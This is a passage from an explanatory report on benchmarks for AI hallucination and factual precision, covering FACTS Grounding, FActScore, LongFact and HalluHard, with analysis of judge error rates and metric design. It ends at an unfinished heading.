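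The company has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells access to HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and high hallucination rates help to sell both. The article announcing the new test ends by inviting readers to get in touch about these products. This does not show that the figures are wrong, but outsiders can't fully check them. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a description of the project that gives May 2026 as its latest update, notes that the articles are private and that the free version of HHEM may behave differently from the commercial one. Keeping the articles private has the benefit that developers can't train their models on them.

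### FACTS Grounding

The prompts for FACTS Grounding were written by people, and each combines a document from the web, a request that needs a fairly long answer, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The writers avoided requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or creative writing, so a low score should mostly reflect poor use of the document. Many of the models were probably trained on some of these web pages. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters less than usual, because the requests are new and the answers must follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

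The judges decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and one unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. They also decide whether the response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even if it is entirely faithful to the document. Vectara's test lacks this measure of usefulness. In the original version, a response failed this second check only if all three judges agreed, and the check lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

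Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the judges and revised their instructions. These are some of the scores from December 2025, most with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points:

| Model | Accurate responses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
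| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

In the original version, the best model scored 83.6% and the worst 61.7%. The scores fell largely because the new judges are stricter. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.6 points above the table's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two versions of the model may differ a little, but the prompts are the same.

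Google also develops some of the models it is testing, and one of the two judges is a Gemini model. Two precautions reduce the risk of bias. The data-science platform Kaggle holds the private prompts and runs the tests, and the second judge comes from OpenAI (Google DeepMind, 2025). Jacovi and colleagues found that the original judges scored their own outputs an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models. If the Gemini judge has a bias of that size, averaging its scores with those of a neutral judge would reduce the bias to about 1.6 points, compared with the 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. However, the original panel included a Claude model and the new one does not.

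### How well judges agree with people

Both versions of FACTS Grounding compared their judges with human labels, on about 400 responses for the first and 320 for the second. The judges made many mistakes of both kinds:

| Judge | Share of unfaithful responses it passed | Share of faithful responses it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *First version* | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
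| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| *Second version* | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 27% |

The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report for the second version imply that people judged 252 of the 320 responses faithful and 68 unfaithful. By the same calculation, GPT-5 wrongly passed 22 of the unfaithful responses and wrongly rejected 69 of the faithful ones.

A judge that passed every response would have been right about 79% of the time on this set, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), but it would have caught no unfaithful responses. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies faithful and unfaithful responses. Both new judges scored about 65 out of 100, compared with about 44 for a judge that passes everything. The three original judges, with their original instructions, scored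 between 53 and 60 on the same responses.

These errors affect the published scores in a predictable way. If g is the true share of faithful responses, p the share of unfaithful ones that a judge passes and r the share of faithful ones that it rejects, the judge reports

score = g(1 − r) + (1 − g)p

With g = 85%, the original judges would report 89% (Gemini), 82% (Claude) and 75% (GPT-4o) for the same responses. The actual results are similar, with the three judges giving GPT-4o's responses to the public prompts 87%, 79% and 72% before the check for usefulness.

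By the same formula and at these error rates, a perfectly faithful model would average only 78% from the two judges on the current version, and a model that was never faithful would still get 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% therefore does not mean that a quarter of its responses contain hallucinations. The scores can't safely be converted back into true rates, however, because o3 and o4-mini score below 42%. Either the judges found many of their responses unhelpful or the error rates vary from model to model.

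Rankings are more reliable than scores. On the public prompts, all three original judges put the same two models last, although their scores for those models differed by up to 21 points. They agreed less at the top, where only the Claude judge ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

The instructions given to the judge matter as much as the choice of judge. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the unfaithful responses as faithful. With another, it accepted 18% of them but rejected 39% of the faithful ones.

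Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. FaithBench has a category for questionable cases, where the label depends on who is judging. It also separates unwanted hallucinations from benign ones, which are absent from the source but supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic. Orrock's record doesn't give her year of death, so adding the correct year would be benign, while inventing one would be unwanted. HHEM's single cut-off can't make this distinction, so a summary with a helpful true detail may count the same as one with a false detail.

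Specially trained detectors, including HHEM, did poorly on FaithBench, which is a deliberately difficult set. This led to FaithJudge, a different kind of judge also developed at Vectara, which Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Before FaithJudge assesses a new summary, it is given other models' summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. These examples show which details models tend to get wrong in that article, and they considerably improve FaithJudge's agreement with human labels. However, people have to label several summaries of each article first, which makes the method expensive to extend to thousands of new documents.

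*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on TRIVIA+, a newer human-annotated dataset that includes very long source texts. The detectors fell well short of the best possible performance, and a general language model with simple instructions did about as well as more elaborate methods. Label errors made detection worse, which is a reason to check human labels carefully before using them to develop a detector.

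Judges may also fail on outputs unlike those their developers tested. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) collected 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The judge tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The questions were short and covered areas such as science and common sense, so judges may not fail in the same way on summaries. The result still shows the need to check a judge against human labels on the kind of output it will score.

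### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. This helps with mathematics and programming, but several tests suggest that it makes models less faithful to a supplied document. On Vectara's new test, the reasoning models that the company singled out all had hallucination rates above 10%, while smaller and simpler models did much better. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, came last in the first version of FACTS Grounding.

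Other results don't fit this pattern. On Vectara's original test, the reasoning model o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, among the lowest. On the current version of FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which reason before answering, rank near the top and do much better than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason. But o3 and o4-mini, which also reason, are at the bottom, so whether a model reasons doesn't determine its rank.

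Comparing different models is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size, training data and style. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off is better. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* did this, scoring out of 100 how closely outputs followed the instructions and context in the prompt. With reasoning on, Claude 4 Opus's score fell from 96 to 92, and that of ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro fell from 88 to 84.

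Those differences are small. All the published scores are multiples of four, which would fit a test of 25 equally weighted items, and a 4-point difference would then be a single item. GPT-5 scored 100 both with reasoning always on and with reasoning switched on automatically when needed. o3 also scored 100 but came second to last on FACTS Grounding, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

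Reasoning models may have high rates on Vectara's test partly because they add background knowledge or draw conclusions that the document doesn't state. If an article gives a company's revenue as $40 million one year and $50 million the next, most readers would say it supports a summary that reports a 25% rise. But Vectara's prompt forbids inference, and a detector that is bad at arithmetic may mark the sentence as unsupported. If many of the errors are of this kind, reasoning models are breaking a rule of the test more often than they are misleading readers. Sorting the errors into benign and unwanted hallucinations, as FaithBench does, could settle this, but Vectara's rates don't separate the two.

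Longer summaries could produce the same result, since each additional claim might not be supported by the document. Training may also contribute, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, as in Olmo 3, does not reward a model for staying within a supplied text. The model could therefore get better at solving problems without becoming more faithful, unless its developers also reward faithfulness.

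Gemini 3 Pro's results are consistent with this last explanation. It scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Cheng and colleagues' test of questions answered from memory and 20 points higher on questions that require a search engine, but 5 points lower on FACTS Grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding, but it also did worse on the other two tests, so its decline was not specific to supplied documents.

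At the end of 2025, some of the newest reasoning models were still less faithful than older or simpler ones. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results don't show whether current ones have the same problem. A convincing test would run a current model with reasoning on and off, keep the summaries the same length, and have people separate harmless additions from false ones.

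## Factual precision in biographies written from memory

When a user asks for a biography of Nell Orrock without supplying her record, the model can rely only on its parametric knowledge, and the evaluator must choose a source to check the output against. That choice can determine the result, since her obituary, for example, supports 2004 as her year of death but her record does not.

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) define FActScore as the share of the separate facts in an output that a chosen source supports. They used Wikipedia as the source. They call this share factual precision because it measures how much of what a model writes is right, not how much of the important information it includes.

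### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with web search. They went through these steps:

1. They sampled 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world.
2. They gave each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name, and set aside replies that declined to answer.
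3. InstructGPT split each sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Human annotators then corrected the list, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.
4. Professional fact-checkers labeled each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported (contradicted or simply absent) or irrelevant to the request.

The score of a single biography y is

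f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Each biography has the same weight, whatever its length.

Smaller units are useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia lists three television shows she supposedly appeared in. It splits into eight atomic facts:

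| Content of the atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia's work on several television shows | supported |
| Garcia's appearance in *ASAP* | supported |
| The full name behind the letters *ASAP* | supported |
| *ASAP* being a television show | supported |
| Garcia's appearance in *Wansapanataym Presents* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* being a television show | irrelevant |
| Garcia's appearance in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
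| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* being a television show | irrelevant |

The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. It would score 4/6, or 67%, without the irrelevant facts, and 1/3, or 33%, if only the three claimed appearances counted. The score therefore depends a good deal on how the annotators divide the sentence and which pieces they keep.

FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well. When two fact-checkers labeled the same biographies, they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. If both fact-checkers used the three labels in their overall proportions, these rates correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, far above the 0.30 for whole references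 in WikiBio.

About 70% of the remaining disagreements came from debatable facts. For instance, Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself, giving both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

### The scores from 2023

The published scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. All three systems are long out of date, but the label shares behind the scores show what the number includes:

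| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Published FActScore | Score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and its score of 58.3% is 50.0/85.8. The denominator therefore includes irrelevant facts, which lower the score just as false ones do. Excluding irrelevant facts would raise the score to 50.0/(50.0 + 27.5), or 64.5%.

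Irrelevant facts can reasonably be either counted or dropped. The statement that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show is true, and its only fault is that it elaborates on a claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. But another output, for a prompt about John Estes, described an actor called William Estes, and dropping irrelevant facts would excuse that mistake entirely. Dropping them raises PerplexityAI's score the most. Min and colleagues found that it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. About a quarter of its biographies contained such irrelevant sentences, compared with about 1% for the other two systems.

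PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported facts and found that 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. In one case, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been a league's pitcher of the year, when he had been its pitcher of the week. Another five were subjective statements, including praise that PerplexityAI had copied from a journalist quoted on Wikipedia. The fact-checkers had marked three others as unsupported by mistake.

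### Rare people and late sentences

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues measured prominence by how often a person is mentioned in Wikipedia or how many views their page gets, whichever was higher. The sample gives each level of prominence equal weight, so the overall score of 58.3% is an average across this range. ChatGPT would have scored close to 80% on a test that used only celebrities.

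Even with search, PerplexityAI scored half as high on the least prominent people as on the most prominent. Earlier studies of short questions had found that retrieval made accuracy largely independent of fame, so writing a whole biography of an obscure person seems harder than looking up one fact about them.

All three systems also made more errors later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this may be because biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and because an early error can lead to others. Their data can't separate these explanations, but a researcher could do so by asking for the same facts in a different order, or by correcting the first error and letting the model continue.

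Averages over all kinds of people can also hide poor results for particular groups. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied methods that give each claim in a biography a confidence score and delete the claims below a threshold. The threshold is chosen using biographies with known errors, so that, say, 90% of the shortened biographies should contain no false claim. Standard methods performed well over the whole dataset but poorly within groups, such as biographies of men or of women. Adding information about the groups to the calculation improved the results.

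### Programs as fact-checkers

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and prompts a language model with them, one atomic fact, and the question "True or False?" A stricter version also hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates how well text from Wikipedia predicts it. The stricter version caught an error in which the language model had labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as true, apparently because of his name, although a passage described him as a Canadian architect.

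Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but they used different checkers for different systems to reach it. The strict checker, based on a Llama model, came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. A ChatGPT-based checker was off by 6.8 points for ChatGPT and 0.8 for PerplexityAI. An evaluator with a new system would not know in advance which checker to trust, and Min and colleagues recommend running both.

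The "error rate" is also the difference between two averages, not the share of facts with a wrong label, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Labeling every fact by coin toss would give any system a score of about 50%, only 8.3 points from the human score for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT-based checker was better than the strict Llama version at finding individual unsupported facts in ChatGPT's biographies, with an F-score of 80 compared with 70. Its overall score was further from the human score because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting facts that Wikipedia does not support.

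The original program depends on commercial models and on Llama weights that are now hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it so that any openly available model can do either job. They chose Olmo to split the biographies and Gemma to check the facts, and rescored the original outputs for a second set of 500 people:

| Model that wrote the biographies | InstructGPT splits, ChatGPT checks | InstructGPT splits, Llama version checks | Olmo splits, Gemma checks |
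|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6% | 46.3% | 37.1% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

The same GPT-4 biographies score 73%, 60% or 50%, depending on the software that checks them. A FActScore is therefore not meaningful without the name of the checker, and scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same one. Rankings are much more stable. Across the ten models that Lage and Ostermann compared, their scores correlated above 0.99 with those from each of the older versions. However, such a high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from very bad to fairly good, and versions can still rank models with similar scores differently, as with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which change places in the middle column.

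The low scores in the last column may come partly from how the biographies were split into facts. On the original human-labeled biographies, Gemma's score for ChatGPT was 60.0%, close to the human score of 58.3%. Lage and Ostermann judged each splitter by how closely each of its facts resembled the nearest human-written one, a method that would not detect repeated or missing facts.

### Facts missing from Wikipedia

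FActScore counts a fact as unsupported whether Wikipedia contradicts it or just omits it. This could exaggerate the error rate for obscure people, whose pages are often short. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 facts marked unsupported in ChatGPT's biographies of people classed as rare or very rare. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere.

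If 10% of the unsupported facts about the most obscure people were true, ChatGPT's score for them would rise from 16% to about 24%. Because the sample of 30 is small, the share could plausibly be as high as 27%, but even that would raise the score only to about 38%. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore can't explain most of the fall from 80%.

Omissions are also hard for the automatic checkers. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT-based checker and found that 70% involved facts that the retrieved passages neither directly supported nor directly contradicted. Confirming that an actor was not in a film, for example, may require reading the whole page.

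The usual remedy is to search the web instead. SAFE, an automatic checker released in 2024, uses a language model with Google Search. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money and reports that this had very little effect on the results. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. However, a web search can also return unreliable pages. It could find Orrock's obituary, but it could also find the fan page that gives her birthplace as Glasgow, and a careless checker would accept either.

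### Omissions, padding and misleading truths

A model can raise its precision by writing less, so higher precision doesn't always mean more correct claims. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports an example from Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model fine-tuned on true and false statements in Hindi. One training method, used with statements about cities, raised the precision of the model's Hindi biographies from 27.5% to 33.7%, but it shortened the average biography from 11.7 claims to 3.4 and reduced the number of correct claims from 3.2 to 1.1. Another method, used with statements about animals, raised precision to 37.0% and correct claims to 4.9.

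Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the number of facts and the share of refusals with every score. In their results, for example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision on the 500 people, but GPT-4 answered slightly more often and wrote 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37. By the ChatGPT-based checker's scores, GPT-4 produced roughly 39 supported facts per request and ChatGPT about 22.

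Because all facts are weighted equally, padding can raise the score. In the Garcia example, two of the four supported facts are about *ASAP* rather than Garcia. A model that followed every doubtful claim with several safe ones ("Leith is in Scotland") would score better without adding information about the person. Equal weights also mean that a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a false claim of a criminal conviction.

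A biography can also mislead when every fact in it is true. In the invented document about the Harbour Quartet, Orrock replaced her brother Tom in 1955. Suppose he left because of an illness. A biography might say, "In 1955 Orrock took her brother's place in the quartet, and he never performed again." Both statements are true and would pass if checked separately, but a reader might conclude that she had forced him out. Min and colleagues give a milder example, a ChatGPT-style biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she regained her place in it. They warn that FActScore may not suit text that deceives by implication. Splitting a text into atomic facts removes the connections between them, so checking each fact more accurately cannot solve this problem.

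Evaluators can instead start from a list of facts and check the biography against it. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes biographies of 524 computer scientists, and the evaluator checks each biography for consistency with every item on a list of facts collected about that person. The list is fixed in advance, so padding a biography can't change the number of facts it is scored on. But the test misses invented claims about anything that isn't on the list.

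### LongFact and F1@K

LongFact, the question set that accompanied SAFE, covers many subjects besides people. It addresses the missing recall with a score called F1@K. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas. If an output has n atomic facts and the source supports S of them, then

precision = S/n

recall up to K = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. K is the number of supported facts that an evaluator considers enough. As long as S is below K, the score simplifies to 2S/(n + K).

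When K = 64, a cautious answer with 20 facts, 19 of them supported, has a precision of 95% but an F1@64 of only 38/84, or 45%. An answer with 100 facts, 70 of them supported, has a precision of 70%, full recall and an F1@64 of 82%. The second answer scores much higher even though it contains 30 unsupported statements and the first contains one.

LongFact's formula corrects the incentive to write too little, but it creates an incentive to write too much because it rewards guessing. Below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S/(n + K), which is half the current score. For the cautious answer this threshold is 23%, so adding a claim that is probably false can still raise the expected score. Under plain precision, the threshold would be 95%.

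The choice of K also matters. Bang and colleagues quote results in which GPT-4 Turbo has an F1@64 of 95.0 but an F1@178 of 66.4. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the same comparison, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, which implies only about 39 supported facts per answer. Recall here depends only on the number of supported facts, all weighted equally, so an answer made up of 64 true but trivial facts would get a perfect F1@64. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a form of recall that takes the importance of facts into account.

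VeriScore, another successor from 2024, focuses on verifiable claims, so it leaves out statements like the praise that PerplexityAI copied. But a program has to decide which claims are verifiable, and this is not easy even for recent models. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 81.7% on this task for atomic facts and GPT-5.2 had 75.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

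The instructions to the model can also change a score. SAFE's procedure adds a request for as many details and examples as possible. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a biography prompt that tells the model to include only facts it is confident about and "not pad with guesses". We expect the same model to have higher precision with the second prompt, so a comparison between papers has to account for the prompt as well as the checker.

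### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures for leading models come from their developer. The table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the share of claims that were factually incorrect when the models had no access to search:

| Model | FActScore biographies | LongFact, specific objects | LongFact, broad concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
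| GPT-4.1 | 6.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 23.5% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| o4-mini | 38.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 in this table is large. The models' scores differ far more on biographies than on broad concepts, which fits the earlier finding that obscure subjects cause the most errors. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, did much better than the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but GPT-5, which does reason, did better still on biographies.

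The figures of 58.3% and 97.2% do not show a rise in FActScore, because they come from different methods. In the method described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the o3 model lists the relevant claims in a response, checks them in groups of ten with up to three web searches per claim, and marks each one true, false or unsure. Min and colleagues counted every claim that Wikipedia did not support against the model. OpenAI counts incorrect claims, so those marked unsure apparently don't count against it. One of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts in 2023 was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities over the years. A statement that vague is hard to refute, and a model could invent many like it about an obscure person without raising its error rate under the newer method.

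The o3 grader also receives the full response, so it could in principle notice when true claims combine to give a misleading overall impression, but its instructions don't tell it to check for this. They use the response only in the model's favor. A claim that conflicts with the evidence counts as an error only if the full response conflicts with the evidence too. There is less reason to worry that o3 favored its own answers, since it gave them one of the worst results in the table.

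With web search, the hallucination rate on biographies fell further, to 1.0% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 5.7% for o3, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's system card. Most of the errors o3 made without search therefore concerned facts that could be found online.

None of these rates shows how much the models wrote. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does so for ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

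| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, non-reasoning | 9.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3 and gave almost as many correct claims, so shorter answers explain little of the improvement. The non-reasoning version improved less over GPT-4o, and its responses contained 13% fewer correct claims. An automatic grader produced these figures too. It agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader had usually caught an error the humans missed.

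A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test, which used conversations where users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in normal use. The selection may also favor the new model. If some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.6 Sol's own, a new model would look better on these conversations even if it were no more accurate overall and made its mistakes elsewhere.

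Small models still make many errors when they write from memory. Before the extra training described above, Qwen-3.5-4B had a precision of 41.3% in English biographies and 27.5% in Hindi ones, so it evidently could not produce in Hindi everything it could in English.

Evaluators have also become more careful about statistics. *It's All Training* (2026) tests models on 500 Wikipedia subjects and calculates its margins of error by resampling whole subjects instead of individual facts. Facts about one person tend to be right or wrong together, because a model that confuses two people will get most of the biography wrong. If 500 biographies have 20 facts each and the correlation within a biography is 0.2, the 10,000 facts carry about as much information as 2,100 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

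## Citations and whether they support the claim

A citation gives an evaluator a source to check a statement against, but it helps only if the cited work exists and supports the statement. Even then, the model may not have used the work in forming the statement.

### Existence, support and use

Suppose a model writes that Nell Orrock's first album, *Low Water*, came out in 1959, which is true. The sentence could carry any of these citations:

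| Citation | Does the work exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented book, *Clarinets of the Forth* | no | no | no |
| Her record, which gives 1958 | yes | no | no |
| Her obituary, which a search program found after the model had written the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Her obituary, which was in the prompt and gave the model the year | yes | yes | yes |

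The claim is true in all four rows, so a test of factual precision would pass it every time. The invented book is the easiest fault to find, because a library search turns up nothing. The problem with the record is more likely to be missed, since a reader who sees that the document is real may not open it. The reader can't tell whether the model used the obituary, because the finished text is the same either way.

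Use does not guarantee support. A model could take the date from the obituary and miscopy it as 1956.

### How HalluHard checks a citation

HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026, tests existence and support together. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, wrote or collected 950 opening questions in four fields, and experts in each field reviewed them:

- **Legal cases (250).** Most come from an existing set of legal questions. A language model wrote another 50 in the style of past California bar exams.
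- **Research questions (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers have between 5 and 30 citations and half have more than 1,000.
- **Medical guidelines (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from guidelines that were public before 2023.
- **Coding (200).** These ask for help in Python, Scala, R or Elixir.

Each conversation has three turns. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation up to that point. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

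Outside coding, the judge then works through these steps:

1. A language model extracts separate claims from the response, each with the work it cites.
2. A planning program searches the web for evidence on each claim, up to five times with five results each, and stops when it has enough.
3. The program downloads the full text of a few of the results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF, and keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
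4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the cited work exists and has the right details, and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own search tool takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if its citation is wrong or the cited source does not support it. HalluHard's project page, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives an example in which a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and writes that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim is a hallucination.

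HalluHard's main advance over SAFE, an earlier checker, is that it draws on full texts. SAFE uses the short snippets that Google returns, which rarely include the table or footnote needed to check a technical claim. However, HalluHard's judge still receives only the passages that a program selects from the full texts, so it could mark a supported claim as unsupported if the program selects the wrong ones.

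Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole response and looks for software that doesn't exist. A response fails if it installs or imports an invented package, or calls a function that a real package lacks, such as read_jsonl in the Python library pandas. Some of the questions make this kind of error more likely. In one, the model is asked for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol, and a model that can name only three real ones has to invent two or list fewer than five.

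The resulting rate differs from the share of statements that are false because it counts a true claim as a hallucination if it cites the wrong paper. It also apparently leaves out false claims with no citation, since the judge extracts only claims that cite something.

### Results without search

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three fields and sampled five claims per response, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field. They used all 200 coding questions, or 600 responses. These are some of the hallucination rates:

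| Model | Medical | Research | Legal | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 95.3% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
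| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 88.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

The average combines two units, since the first three columns are shares of claims and the coding column is a share of whole responses. Excluding coding, Opus 4.5 averages 71.5% without search and 30.6% with it.

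These rates are much higher than the 1% to 3% of claims that OpenAI reported as incorrect in GPT-5's biographies and LongFact answers, mostly because the tasks differ. LongFact covers well-documented topics and doesn't require citations. In HalluHard, a model without search must name a specific paper or guideline from memory and correctly state what it contains. A model may correctly state that a drug blocks a certain enzyme but be unable to identify the guideline and page that mention it. Rates are lower for legal questions, perhaps because bar-exam questions rely on well-known rules and cases.

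Larger and newer models did better within each company's range. Reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at the lowest reasoning setting, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning produces longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong. That explains why answers would contain more errors, but it explains a higher rate per claim only if the additional claims are riskier than the rest.

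In the legal questions, rates also rose from turn to turn. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong citations in a first answer reappeared in later ones, which fits with a model building on its own mistakes. Follow-up questions may also be harder, since they tend to ask for more detail. Replacing the wrong citations in the conversation with correct ones before the second question would show how much of the rise comes from repetition. In coding, rates fell as conversations narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

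A smaller experiment with 350 short questions compared invented works with obscure real ones. Models tended to abstain when asked about a research paper that doesn't exist, but gave wrong answers more often when asked about a real paper with fewer than 50 citations. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, where an obscure paper leaves enough of a trace to make a guess look worthwhile and an invented title leaves none.

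### Does search help?

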